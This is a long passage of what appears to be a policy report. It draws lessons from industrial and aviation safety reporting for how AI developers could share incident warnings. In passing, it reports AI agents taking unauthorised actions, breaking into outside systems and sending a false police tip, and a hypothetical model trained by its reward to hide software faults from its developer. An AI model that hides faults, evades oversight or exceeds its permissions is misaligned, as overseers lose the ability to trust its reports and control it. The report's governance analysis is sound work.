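Transocean had drawn the right lesson from the North Sea incident. In an internal presentation, it warned that "tested barriers can fail" and asked what signs of trouble a crew should look for. On 14 April, six days before the disaster, the company sent a blander advisory to some of its North Sea rigs. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reported that, according to Transocean, neither document reached the Deepwater Horizon's crew. Transocean also argued that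 the earlier incident was irrelevant because it involved a different barrier and a different stage of work. The commission called these differences largely cosmetic and thought events might have unfolded very differently if the crew had been told about the incident and trained on its lessons.

There is some doubt about what the crew knew. Fox News' *Safety warning preceded gulf rig blast*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that a warning memo prompted by the North Sea incident reached the rig in early April. If so, the crew received the warning but did not apply it to the test in front of them, and better distribution would not have fixed that. The commission found that neither BP nor Transocean had an internal procedure for interpreting the test or had formally trained its staff to do so.

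Each warning began inside the company whose plant or rig later had the accident, so commercial secrecy does not explain either failure. BP had the same weakness. After three serious accidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, its chief executive promised that the company would learn from them. In 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and an independent panel found that BP had repeated the failings of Grangemouth. An AI developer that cannot pass warnings between its own teams is unlikely to give its rivals useful ones.

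Contractors could have passed the lessons between competitors. Transocean worked for both Shell and BP, much as Irregular tested models for four AI developers. Halliburton, which supplied the cement at Macondo, had also cemented a well off Australia that blew out in August 2009 when its seal failed. *Changing Business as Usual*, another chapter of the commission's report, notes that an Australian inquiry declined to criticise Halliburton because the well's operator had been in charge. A contractor expected only to follow each customer's instructions has little reason to tell one customer what it learned while working for another.

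### The chemical industry's database and code

In 1985 the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, a professional society, set up the Center for Chemical Process Safety, which companies pay to join. The center publishes engineering guidance and runs a shared incident database. Companies describe their accidents and near misses, and the center removes details that would identify the company. A company has to contribute its own reports before it can read those from other companies. Kolt and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI developers.

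The industry's better-known response was Responsible Care, a code of conduct that the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted in 1989. The association, a lobby group now called the American Chemistry Council, had good reason to worry about the industry's image. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, and King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990.

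Every member of the association had to adopt the code, which contained more than 100 management practices. These prescribed actions rather than specific results. The pollution code, for example, required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had expelled nobody for this by the time of the study, published in 2000.

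### Slower progress on pollution, fewer accidents

King and Lenox tested whether such a gentle programme worked. They used official records of toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

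Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, possibly because they had the most to gain from the programme's good reputation. Members then improved more slowly than other companies. Weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 improvement sped up mainly among non-members.

This doesn't prove that joining made companies worse. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies, though that stricter test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The study's firmer finding is that the programme showed no sign of making its members improve faster.

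The evidence on accidents is more encouraging. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies between 1988 and 2001. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that member plants had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But this raw comparison is unfair if companies with more dangerous plants were more likely to join.

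To correct for this, the researchers needed a factor that encouraged companies to join but had no direct effect on accidents. They used the share of a company's toxic releases made up of pollutants that federal rules already required it to reduce. A company with a large share would have to cut pollution anyway, so joining cost it less. By this method, Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 member plants a year, a 69.3 per cent reduction. A second method, which compared member plants with similar non-member plants, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year.

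The larger estimate is doubtful because it implies that, without the programme, member plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times the actual rate at non-member plants. It is also statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, rather than the more usual 5 per cent. The smaller estimate seems more believable. It would still mean a reduction of roughly 30 per cent, and the researchers value the avoided losses at $180 million a year.

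The two studies are compatible because one measures accidents and the other measures pollution. An accident destroys a company's equipment and raises its insurance and legal costs, so its managers benefit from preventing one. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that safety can improve a great deal when senior managers simply pay attention to it, and the programme made chief executives sign reports and answer to their peers. Cutting pollution, however, often requires expensive new equipment, and at the time companies were free to release several of the chemicals on the official list. In separate work, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that members did not reduce their pollution.

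AI developers have a similar mix of incentives. A company can easily act on a warning that a test machine has an open internet connection, and it could be sued for ignoring the warning. Acting on a warning that a training method produces deceptive models may require the company to retrain its product and delay a release. The record of Responsible Care suggests that peer pressure could be enough to make companies fix the first kind of problem but not the second.

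### What outside certification changed

Critics did not trust companies to assess themselves. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 facilities in the programme and asked nine questions about policies they were supposed to make public. Only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those answered every question (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). In 1996 the association introduced reviews by people from other companies. When the campaigners repeated their test two years later, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to provide the information.

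The association then made independent certification compulsory from 2005. Outside auditors had to check headquarters and individual plants, and members had to renew their certificates every three years. Quality Digest reports that members also had to report their performance to the association, which published it online.

King and Lenox had suggested this kind of reform, but researchers have not found that it worked. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data from 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010, and found no significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants over the same period.

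Serious accidents are rare, so the first study could have missed a modest benefit. There may also have been little safety benefit left to gain from membership. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues no longer found a significant safety advantage for members in data from 1995 to 2010. They suggest that the programme had helped mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

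The emissions result is harder to excuse, because pollution was where the programme most needed help. One likely reason is that auditors certified a company's management system (its procedures for setting goals and checking progress), and a company could have good procedures without demanding goals. The outside audits planned for AI companies could have the same weakness if they check whether a developer has a process for handling warnings but not whether it fixed the faults it was warned about.

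Responsible Care may also have reduced the pressure that led companies to create it. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one chemical company's accident did more harm to others after a major industry crisis, then less once the programme existed. Members therefore had less to fear from a careless competitor, which was good for their shareholders but weakened the kind of shared fear that had motivated the nuclear utilities.

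### The offshore industry's safety center

The presidential commission on Deepwater Horizon wanted oil companies to create a body like INPO in addition to stronger government oversight. Its staff said the body should audit companies independently and have the power to reward and punish them, according to Insurance Journal (2010). They also said a lobbying group such as the American Petroleum Institute (API) should not run it.

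API wrote many of the industry's technical standards, which the government had often adopted as regulations, but it also campaigned against rules that could raise its members' costs. An industry representative told the commission that API's safety standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could already meet. API had spent years resisting a requirement for companies to have complete safety management systems, and had opposed changes to the incident reporting rule that would have helped identify risks. According to Oil Change International's *API is compromised says deepwater report*, the commission concluded that API was "culturally ill-suited to drive a safety revolution".

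API objected that the commission had cast doubt on a whole industry after reviewing a single incident (Van Ryan, 2011, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*). But the commission also listed 79 accidents between 1996 and 2009 in which companies lost control of a well in the Gulf of Mexico. It found that offshore workers in US waters died at more than four times the European rate from 2004 to 2009, although many of the same companies operated in both places. This suggests that regulation and company culture made a large difference, though the comparison can't separate their effects.

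The industry created a Center for Offshore Safety, but placed it inside API. More than five years later, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, were still calling for an independent organisation with no advocacy role, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization* (2016). They suggested separating the center from API. They also wanted membership to be mandatory for every organisation in the offshore industry, according to WorkBoat's *Report offshore safety culture reform must go further*.

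In 2015, the US government opened SafeOCS, a confidential reporting system for offshore operations. Companies and workers send their reports to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, which does not regulate drilling. By law, the bureau cannot give the offshore regulator identifiable reports to use in enforcement. It analyses the reports and publishes the combined results. Near-miss reports are voluntary, but since 2016 federal rules have required companies to report failures of the equipment that keeps wells under control.

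### Audits, expulsion and lobbying

The fall in chemical accidents, the best measured result in either industry, came when Responsible Care had none of the features its critics wanted. It had no outside certification and had not expelled anyone for breaking the code, and a lobbying group ran it. Companies apparently needed only a reminder to do what was already in their interest.

Responsible Care is weak evidence against outside audits and expulsion. It added the audits late and aimed them at procedures. The association didn't expel any members in the years that King and Lenox studied, so the effect of doing so is unknown. King and Lenox argue that effective self-regulation probably needs penalties imposed by well-informed outsiders. INPO was backed by a regulator that could close a plant, but no such regulator backed Responsible Care's pollution goals.

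The case for separating safety work from lobbying rests mainly on API's conduct, because no study compares similar safety bodies with and without a lobbying role. API opposed better incident reporting even though it was supposed to help its members learn from incidents, which is a clear example of the conflict between the two roles. The Frontier Model Forum has a milder version of this conflict, since it runs its members' exchange and also advises Congress on the rules those members might face.

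## The case for a neutral confidential reporting service

Companies are reluctant to admit mistakes to a lobbying group, and even more so to an agency that can fine them. Supporters of a neutral reporting service argue that people and firms report their own errors honestly only to someone who can neither punish them nor profit from what they reveal. American aviation has tested this idea since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send accounts of their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names and passes on the warnings. Wei and Heim call this service the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting run by a non-regulator.

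### The warning before TWA flight 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was flying through cloud towards Dulles airport, near Washington. A controller cleared it for its approach when it was still 44 miles away, without giving a minimum altitude. The crew descended to 1,800 feet, which was safe only much closer to the runway, and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died, according to the FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*. (The FAA, or Federal Aviation Administration, regulates American aviation and runs air traffic control.)

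Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place. They landed safely, discovered the error only afterwards, and reported it through a new company scheme that promised pilots anonymity and no punishment. NASA's *ASRS* recounts that United warned its own pilots, but there was no established way to tell TWA's.

However, the airline had also contacted the FAA's control tower at Dulles, according to the accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines. The airline's representative understood that controllers would in future clear flights for this approach closer to the airport, and monitor them on radar when they had time. The airline then decided it didn't need to recommend any changes to the FAA.

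TWA already knew about the general danger too. In July 1970 it had written to the FAA that pilots and controllers needed to agree on what a clearance without an altitude meant, and called the situation potentially disastrous. The FAA sent its controllers a cautionary notice that December, but cancelled it less than six months later. The US Air Force had been raising a similar question since 1967.

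Sending United's notice to TWA might still have saved flight 514. During the descent, the captain noticed that his chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for that part of the route, but decided that the controller's clearance overrode it. United had told pilots in the notice that "cleared for approach" generally left them responsible for their own altitude. But sharing the notice would not have fixed the confusing procedure. The FAA had known about that problem for years, and the NTSB counted the agency's failure to resolve it as a contributing cause of the crash.

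### Why the regulator turned to NASA

Witnesses told the NTSB that people did not report unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. In May 1975 the FAA responded with its own reporting programme, which offered a limited exemption from discipline. William Reynard, who later directed the NASA service, writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that this was not enough because pilots and others in aviation distrusted a scheme in which the agency that enforced the rules also collected and used their confessions.

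The FAA therefore asked NASA to take over. NASA had aviation expertise but no power to fine anyone or suspend a licence. The reports would help NASA's research on human error, which did not threaten the people who sent them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA provides most of the money and grants the immunity, while NASA receives the reports and guarantees confidentiality. A committee drawn from across aviation advises NASA on how to run the system.

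### From a report to an alert

A person can report on paper or online, using a form with a separate strip for their name and contact details. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, in both cases with the person's name attached.

If a report reveals a hazard, the analysts can send an alert to an organisation with the authority to fix it. The analysts may also call the reporter for more detail. NASA then returns the strip with a date stamp, keeps no copy, and removes other identifying details. According to Reynard, these include the names of companies as well as individuals. Reports that analysts select for further study go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

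NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes a 2023 problem similar to the one at Dulles. Pilots' charts and controllers' charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, the circuit an aircraft flies while it waits. After an alert, an FAA office said it was informing the controllers involved and expected to have corrected charts by October.

NASA cannot order a repair. Reynard adds that NASA's analysts are not allowed to contact other people to check whether a report is true. This protects the reporter but leaves the investigation to whoever receives an alert.

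### What the immunity covers

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) promises that, except in cases of crimes and accidents, the FAA will not seek the identity of anyone involved in a reported incident or use the report as evidence when it enforces its rules.

The second promise applies when the FAA learns of a violation from another source. It may still find that the person broke the rules, but it will not impose a civil fine or suspend their licence if they meet four conditions:

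- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person lacked the necessary qualifications or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The stamped strip provides that proof. Air traffic controllers have separate arrangements for the second promise.

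The FAA narrowed the original exemption in 1979. Reynard argues that the broader version would eventually have ended the programme because it conflicted too much with enforcement. He thinks a reporting service could succeed without the second promise, but not without the first.

AI developers could not simply copy this bargain. A pilot needs a licence to work, so protecting it is a valuable reward for reporting. An AI engineer has no licence to lose and is more likely to fear her employer. The employer may fear lawsuits from customers and state governments, which a promise from one federal agency would not prevent.

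### Two million reports and few measured benefits

The service received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. It has now received more than 2.3 million, according to *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) in CALLBACK, the service's newsletter. The FAA says there has been no breach of confidentiality while NASA has run the service. This record is strong evidence that people will volunteer their mistakes to an organisation they trust.

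It's much harder to tell how many accidents the service has prevented. The newsletter calls this "unknowable", though it credits ASRS with contributing to several reforms, including a 1981 rule that bars pilots from non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight. NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what goes wrong. In 2020, for example, reports fell by 39 per cent as the pandemic reduced air travel, so the drop is little evidence that each flight was safer.

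In the ten years to 2023, NASA received about 928,000 reports and issued 1,556 alerts, or about one for every 600 reports. A quarter of the alerts concerned the condition or maintenance of airport facilities, which usually have an obvious owner who can repair them. If an alert concerned a common method of training AI models, it would not be obvious who should fix the problem.

In an early account, Billings, one of the service's founders, reported that NASA issued 130 alert bulletins in the service's first three months. It received replies to 108, and action was under way on 70, just over half of the total. An AI service could usefully publish the same kinds of figures.

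### How airlines pool their flight data

ASRS depends on someone noticing a mistake and deciding to report it. Flight recorders can also reveal mistakes that nobody noticed. In 2007 the FAA and the airlines began combining such data through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS). It draws on flight recorders, employees' safety reports and the FAA's own records, including radar data.

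MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, holds and analyses the airlines' pooled data, so the airlines do not hand their recordings to one another. A board of government and industry representatives oversees the studies. An airline can compare, for instance, how often its aircraft receive terrain warnings on approach to a particular airport with the combined rate for the industry, but it cannot look up a named competitor's rate.

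Participants also agree not to use the information for marketing or discipline. An airline cannot advertise that its pilots make fewer unstable approaches than a rival's, and managers cannot use the pooled data to punish a pilot. Without the ban on marketing, competitors could use an airline's unflattering data in their advertisements.

A similar arrangement could help AI developers find incidents that their staff have missed. A neutral organisation could count how often agents reach the internet from tests that should be sealed, and tell each developer how its rate compares with the average. Anthropic's review found six affected runs among about 141,000. A developer that found none in a similar number of runs would have reason to check whether its search was good enough.

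Averages reveal more about each company when few take part. If there are two, each can work out the other's figure from the average and its own. With six, each can calculate the average for the other five. That average wouldn't identify the company with the worst record, but a sudden jump in it after a rival's widely reported incident might. The steward could publish wide ranges instead of exact averages, though they would be less useful.

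### The close calls before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. Records from before the collision already contained warning signs. The NTSB's preliminary report covered about 944,000 airline flights at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. On 15,214 occasions, an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

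The first figure includes many encounters that were probably not dangerous, since pilots near a busy airport may legally keep apart by sight. The 85 closest cases, about two a month on average, are more worrying. The NTSB also found that, from 2011 to 2024, a helicopter triggered an airliner's collision alarm at the airport at least once a month. In January 2026, the board's finding of probable cause included the FAA's failure to review its helicopter routes and the available data, and to act on earlier recommendations.

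This is a serious objection to relying on a neutral reporting service. Aviation had confidential reports, pooled data and a regulator that could move the helicopter route, yet the route stayed open. The collision shows that collecting reports of near misses isn't enough unless somebody is required to look for patterns in them and is accountable for the response. It doesn't show that pilots would have been equally candid without confidentiality, or that the system failed to prevent other accidents.

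Wei and Heim point out that regulators may avoid seeking reports that could make them look bad. A neutral steward has less reason to avoid such reports, but it usually lacks the power to require a fix. One remedy would be to require every recipient of a serious alert to reply by a deadline, and to publish a list of unanswered alerts. The steward could publish this list without revealing who sent the original reports.

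### A near-miss service for AI

Near misses are valuable partly because they are common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported incidents caused no harm and less than 1 per cent caused major harm. A reporting system limited to serious harm would miss most of these opportunities to learn.

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a hub that would apply the aviation model to AI. Bills introduced in Congress in 2024 proposed creating or exploring voluntary reporting through NIST. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes that an independent organisation collect voluntary reports, compulsory reports from companies and reports from the public, and that a separate agency investigate major incidents. CSET found that healthcare systems that relied on voluntary reports had missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare.

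Wei and Heim's framework breaks the design of a reporting system into seven choices. The table applies it to ASRS and to a possible service for AI.

| Design choice | Aviation's ASRS | A near-miss service for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Learning, with accountability left to another system |
| Who reports, and to whom | Mostly individuals, to NASA | Companies, their employees or both, to a neutral steward |
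| Type of incident | Safety | Safety, with attacks on models left to existing security channels |
| Level of risk | Hazards and near misses | The same, including those in training and internal testing |
| Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary | Voluntary, alongside compulsory reports of serious harm |
| Anonymity | Confidential, then anonymous | The same, but harder to protect |
| Action after a report | Alerts and a public database | Alerts to every affected developer and a record of their replies |

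The most important choice may be whether the service accepts reports from companies or from individuals. ASRS accepts a pilot's report without the airline's approval. If an AI service did the same, the engineer at the hypothetical developer Alder could send her note about hidden software faults directly to the steward, and Alder's lawyers could not delay it or reduce it to one vague sentence.

Alder would object that her account contained trade secrets, and her employment contract might forbid her to send it. A pilot can usually report a missed altitude without revealing how the airline makes money, but an engineer may have to describe the reward that taught a model to hide its faults, which the company may consider secret. A service that accepted reports only from companies would avoid this conflict, but it would receive only what they were willing to send. A workable compromise might let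 employees report the behaviour they saw and how to test for it, while the steward asked the company for any secret details.

The steward would also need to check such reports. In aviation, the organisation that receives an alert can inspect the runway sign or the chart. But the reward team at Birch, Alder's rival, might have to delay a release to investigate an anonymous claim that could be wrong or could come from a competitor trying to slow Birch down. A steward that could reproduce the problem on a real model would be much more persuasive than one that only forwarded the claim.

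### Candidates for the role of steward

Government institutes have some of the qualities that a neutral reporting service needs. Britain's AI Security Institute can test models itself, does not compete with their makers and has published an account of an incident from its own tests. NIST also has technical staff and no regulatory role. But both belong to governments with their own interests, and companies might worry that a confidential report would reach officials who buy AI for defence or write laws about it. A legal barrier between the service and other officials would help, as would a published rule on when the service must break confidentiality.

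An evaluator such as METR is independent of any single developer and might understand a report more quickly, because it already studies how models cheat and evade oversight. But it needs developers' cooperation to do its main work. As the service's steward, it might hesitate to press a company about an unanswered alert if the company could respond by restricting its access.

The Frontier Model Forum already runs an exchange, so it could probably start soonest. But its members govern it, which makes it the least neutral candidate, and companies outside it would have good reason not to trust it with reports of their mistakes. It would work better as one channel for distributing the steward's alerts.

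A government institute with its own testing staff looks like the best of these options, if the law keeps its reporting service separate from enforcement. NASA's experience suggests that an existing body could run the service. According to CALLBACK, NASA runs a confidential close-call service for railways as well as its aviation one. But much of NASA's credibility comes from analysts who have worked as pilots, controllers or mechanics. An AI service would need people who have trained frontier models, and many of them still work for the companies or own shares in them.

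### Whether evaluators can carry warnings between labs

Evaluators who work inside several companies could carry some warnings without waiting for anyone to file a report. ITPro describes what OpenAI will show its four new evaluators:

- METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards.
- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether existing safeguards would catch them.
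- Goodfire will analyse models during training.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Depending on the work, they can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, and talk to the engineers responsible. This access is enough to find a fault like Alder's before any customer uses the model. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish its findings. ITPro's account of the agreements mentions public reports but no right to warn another developer privately.

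Confidentiality agreements commonly restrict how people use information as well as whom they tell. Suppose an evaluator learns at one developer, Alder, that a model is hiding faults, and then starts comparing reports with programs at a competitor, Birch. The evaluator has told Birch nothing about Alder, but it may have used Alder's confidential information to choose the test. Under a strict agreement, it would have to ignore a danger it had good reason to suspect.

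Some technology contracts contain a "residuals" clause, which lets people use general knowledge they remember after seeing confidential material. A narrower clause for AI evaluators could let them run a safety test at any client, regardless of where they learned it was needed, and describe a dangerous behaviour to other developers after a short delay. The company where they found the problem could remove trade secrets from the description but could not veto its release.

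Developers might respond by giving evaluators less access, especially if an evaluator also works for a close competitor. A common clause would reduce this risk, because every company would give up the same control and receive warnings in return. The White House accord already commits its signatories to independent assessment, so a standard contract for assessors would be a natural place for this clause.

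Irregular, the testing company at the centre of the summer's incidents, told several clients within days about a problem they shared. But the fault was in its own test environment, so Irregular had a direct reason to warn everyone using it. An evaluator that finds a fault in a developer's secret training method would be less free to tell others.

### Removing names when there are only a few companies

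De-identification works well in aviation because thousands of crews fly similar aircraft on similar routes. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a report's technical details alone may reveal who sent it, and removing those details could make the warning useless.

The steward can partly avoid this problem by sending out a test instead of an account of the incident. For Alder's fault, it could ask every developer to check a sample of its models' fault reports against the programs those reports describe. Birch would know what to look for without learning how Alder designs its rewards. Alder would receive the same request, so the list of recipients would not identify the source.

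This works best for faults visible in a model's behaviour. Some warnings make sense only with details of the training method, and a few will concern a technique so unusual that any description identifies its owner. The steward could hold a less urgent report until it receives a similar one from another company, or release several together. An urgent warning cannot wait, so the service would have to tell reporters in advance under what conditions it might send an alert that rivals could trace back to them.

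Even imperfect anonymity has some value. A competitor may guess correctly that a warning came from Alder, but a lawyer can't quote that guess in court as Alder's signed admission. If the steward destroys the original report, as NASA does, it will have less to hand over when somebody demands the source. But destroying the report too soon would prevent Birch from asking a follow-up question, so the steward would need to keep a confidential line to Alder open until other developers had run the test.

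## The case for compulsory reports that a regulator passes on

Supporters of compulsory reporting for AI expect voluntary schemes to miss the companies and events that matter most, since a confidential service receives only what people choose to report. They want something similar to the system for American nuclear plants, whose owners must tell the regulator about serious damage to a reactor. The regulator can then warn every other plant and, if a warning isn't enough, order repairs.

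### What voluntary disclosure left out

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing. The figure is from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga. The writer counts over 80, though Mitiga has a commercial interest in the problem looking large. About half of the incidents reached an outside party, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of one breach. CNA reports that some companies disclosed incidents only after independent researchers had discovered them.

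In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no information that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI had a framework for reporting serious incidents. CSET notes that in cybersecurity, the US government had already moved from relying on standards to requiring reports in selected areas.

A legal deadline would have shortened some of the summer's delays but not others. Google apparently knew about Gemini's break-ins for seven weeks before it confirmed them, and a duty to report could have led it to disclose them sooner. But on 18 July one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and nobody at the company noticed for 72 days. Reporting deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident, so Anthropic's deadline would not have started until late September.

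### GovAI's seven recommendations

Zaheed Kara, who wrote GovAI's policy brief of September 2026, argues from the attack on Hugging Face. The investigations that followed were voluntary and limited. They produced concrete lessons, but left important questions unanswered. Existing laws did not require anything more thorough, so a future incident could reveal a serious fault without anybody having to report it or tell other developers. Kara recommends that policymakers:

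1. extend compulsory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable attribution, so that investigators can tell whose agent did something;
5. specify what data developers must preserve;
6. pilot safe harbours (legal protection for companies that report early and candidly);
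7. require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and ensure that the whole industry learns the lessons.

Better attribution would have helped Hugging Face, which published its warning before anyone knew whose agents had attacked it. Preserved transcripts would help an investigator resolve the conflicting accounts of when Gemini stopped.

The seventh recommendation matters most to rival developers, since the others mainly improve a regulator's knowledge. It is also the hardest to put into practice, because someone must decide which lessons apply elsewhere, write them in a form other companies can use, and find out what those companies did in response. Nuclear and aviation regulators have done this for decades.

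### How the damage at Davis-Besse reached other plants

On 7 March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's lid. The rules then required a plant to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within eight hours of discovering serious damage to a main safety barrier, and to send a written report within 60 days. On 12 March, without waiting for the written report, the NRC sent the operators of all pressurised-water reactors, the type at Davis-Besse, an information notice describing the damage.

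The NRC uses an information notice to warn operators about a problem. It expects them to consider whether the problem could affect their own plants, but the notice's standard wording includes "no specific action or written response is required".

Six days later the NRC issued a bulletin, which did require a response. Operators had 15 days to describe how they had inspected their reactor lids and to justify continuing to run. They also had to report the results of their next inspection. None reported a hole like the one at Davis-Besse. In February 2003 the NRC issued an order requiring specific inspections on a schedule that depended on a lid's age and operating temperature. An operator that disobeys an order can face a fine or lose its licence.

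The three documents suit different levels of certainty. The NRC could send the notice within five days because it did not need to know exactly what had caused the damage or what each plant should do about it. By the time it issued the order, it had answers from every operator.

In 2001, before anybody found the hole, the NRC's staff had also drafted an order that would have closed Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year, but the owner won its delay until February. Compulsory reports and the power to close a plant therefore did not guarantee that the regulator would act, especially when the owner was giving it false information.

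AI developers would probably need something like the notice and the bulletin most often. Suppose a regulator learned that a model at a hypothetical company, Alder, hides software faults from its developer. Within days, the regulator could send every developer a test for the same behaviour and require each to report the result within a month. It could do this without knowing how to fix the behaviour. An order to change how companies reward their models would need much stronger evidence, because a mistaken order could make every model worse.

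### Directives that bind every operator of an aircraft type

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that grounded about 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel until their operators had inspected them. By 8 January, both United Airlines and Alaska had found loose parts on other aircraft.

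An airworthiness directive legally binds anyone who operates an affected aircraft. The FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition in a product that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The FAA can act quickly because aircraft makers must report certain serious defects within 24 hours of identifying them, and because it knows which aircraft share a design.

The comparison with AI is closer for a developer's customers than for its rivals. The directive on the 737 bound every airline that flew the affected aircraft, but it did not require Airbus to inspect anything. An AI version could require every company using a particular agent to cut off the agent's access to payment systems until the developer had fixed a fault. The nuclear approach of sending a warning and demanding an answer is better suited to finding out whether a competitor's model has the same fault.

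Binding directives can also spread an incomplete lesson. After a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA ordered operators to give pilots instructions for dealing with unwanted movements of the horizontal tail, but its directive did not name the flight-control software that had caused them. The fault remained in the aircraft, and in March 2019 the same software contributed to a second crash, in Ethiopia, which killed 157 people.

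### What AI reporting rules send to other developers

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice gives the details. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation.

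| Rules | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What reaches other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", which in most cases requires actual harm | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public authority if the danger is imminent | Anonymised, combined information once a year |
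| New York, RAISE Act | The same definition | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | An annual report |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine sharing of lessons |
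| US federal practices | A control incident or near miss | None | Affected parties, NIST and the NSA | Lessons shared with partners, and some public disclosure |

None of these rules works like an NRC notice. California's emergency office may pass reports to the governor, lawmakers and other government bodies. It does not have to warn developers, and the state's public records law does not cover the reports. If Alder reports a fault in February, its rival Birch may learn of it the following January as part of a total, without the details it would need to know what to test.

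The European code requires more from the reporting company. According to the Future of Life Institute, a report must cover the chain of events, the model's involvement, the root cause and the corrective actions. The company must update it every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then send a final report within 60 days. Such a report would contain most of what a rival needs. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the attack on Hugging Face, but GovAI points out that the rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

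California officials said the same attack did not meet the state's threshold for a compulsory report, which is understandable given the wording of SB 53. Nobody was killed or injured, which rules out the categories for stolen models and loss of control, since both require a death or injury. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The only category left was for deceptive models, which requires evidence of increased catastrophic risk but no actual harm.

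OpenAI's agents had taken over an internal tool and broken into another company, so a lawyer could have argued that the incident met this last test. But a reporting law should not depend on a difficult argument about catastrophe in the first days of an investigation. California sued OpenAI in November over its agents' cyberattacks, so it evidently considered the events serious, even though its officials had found no duty to report this incident.

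### The October 2026 federal practices

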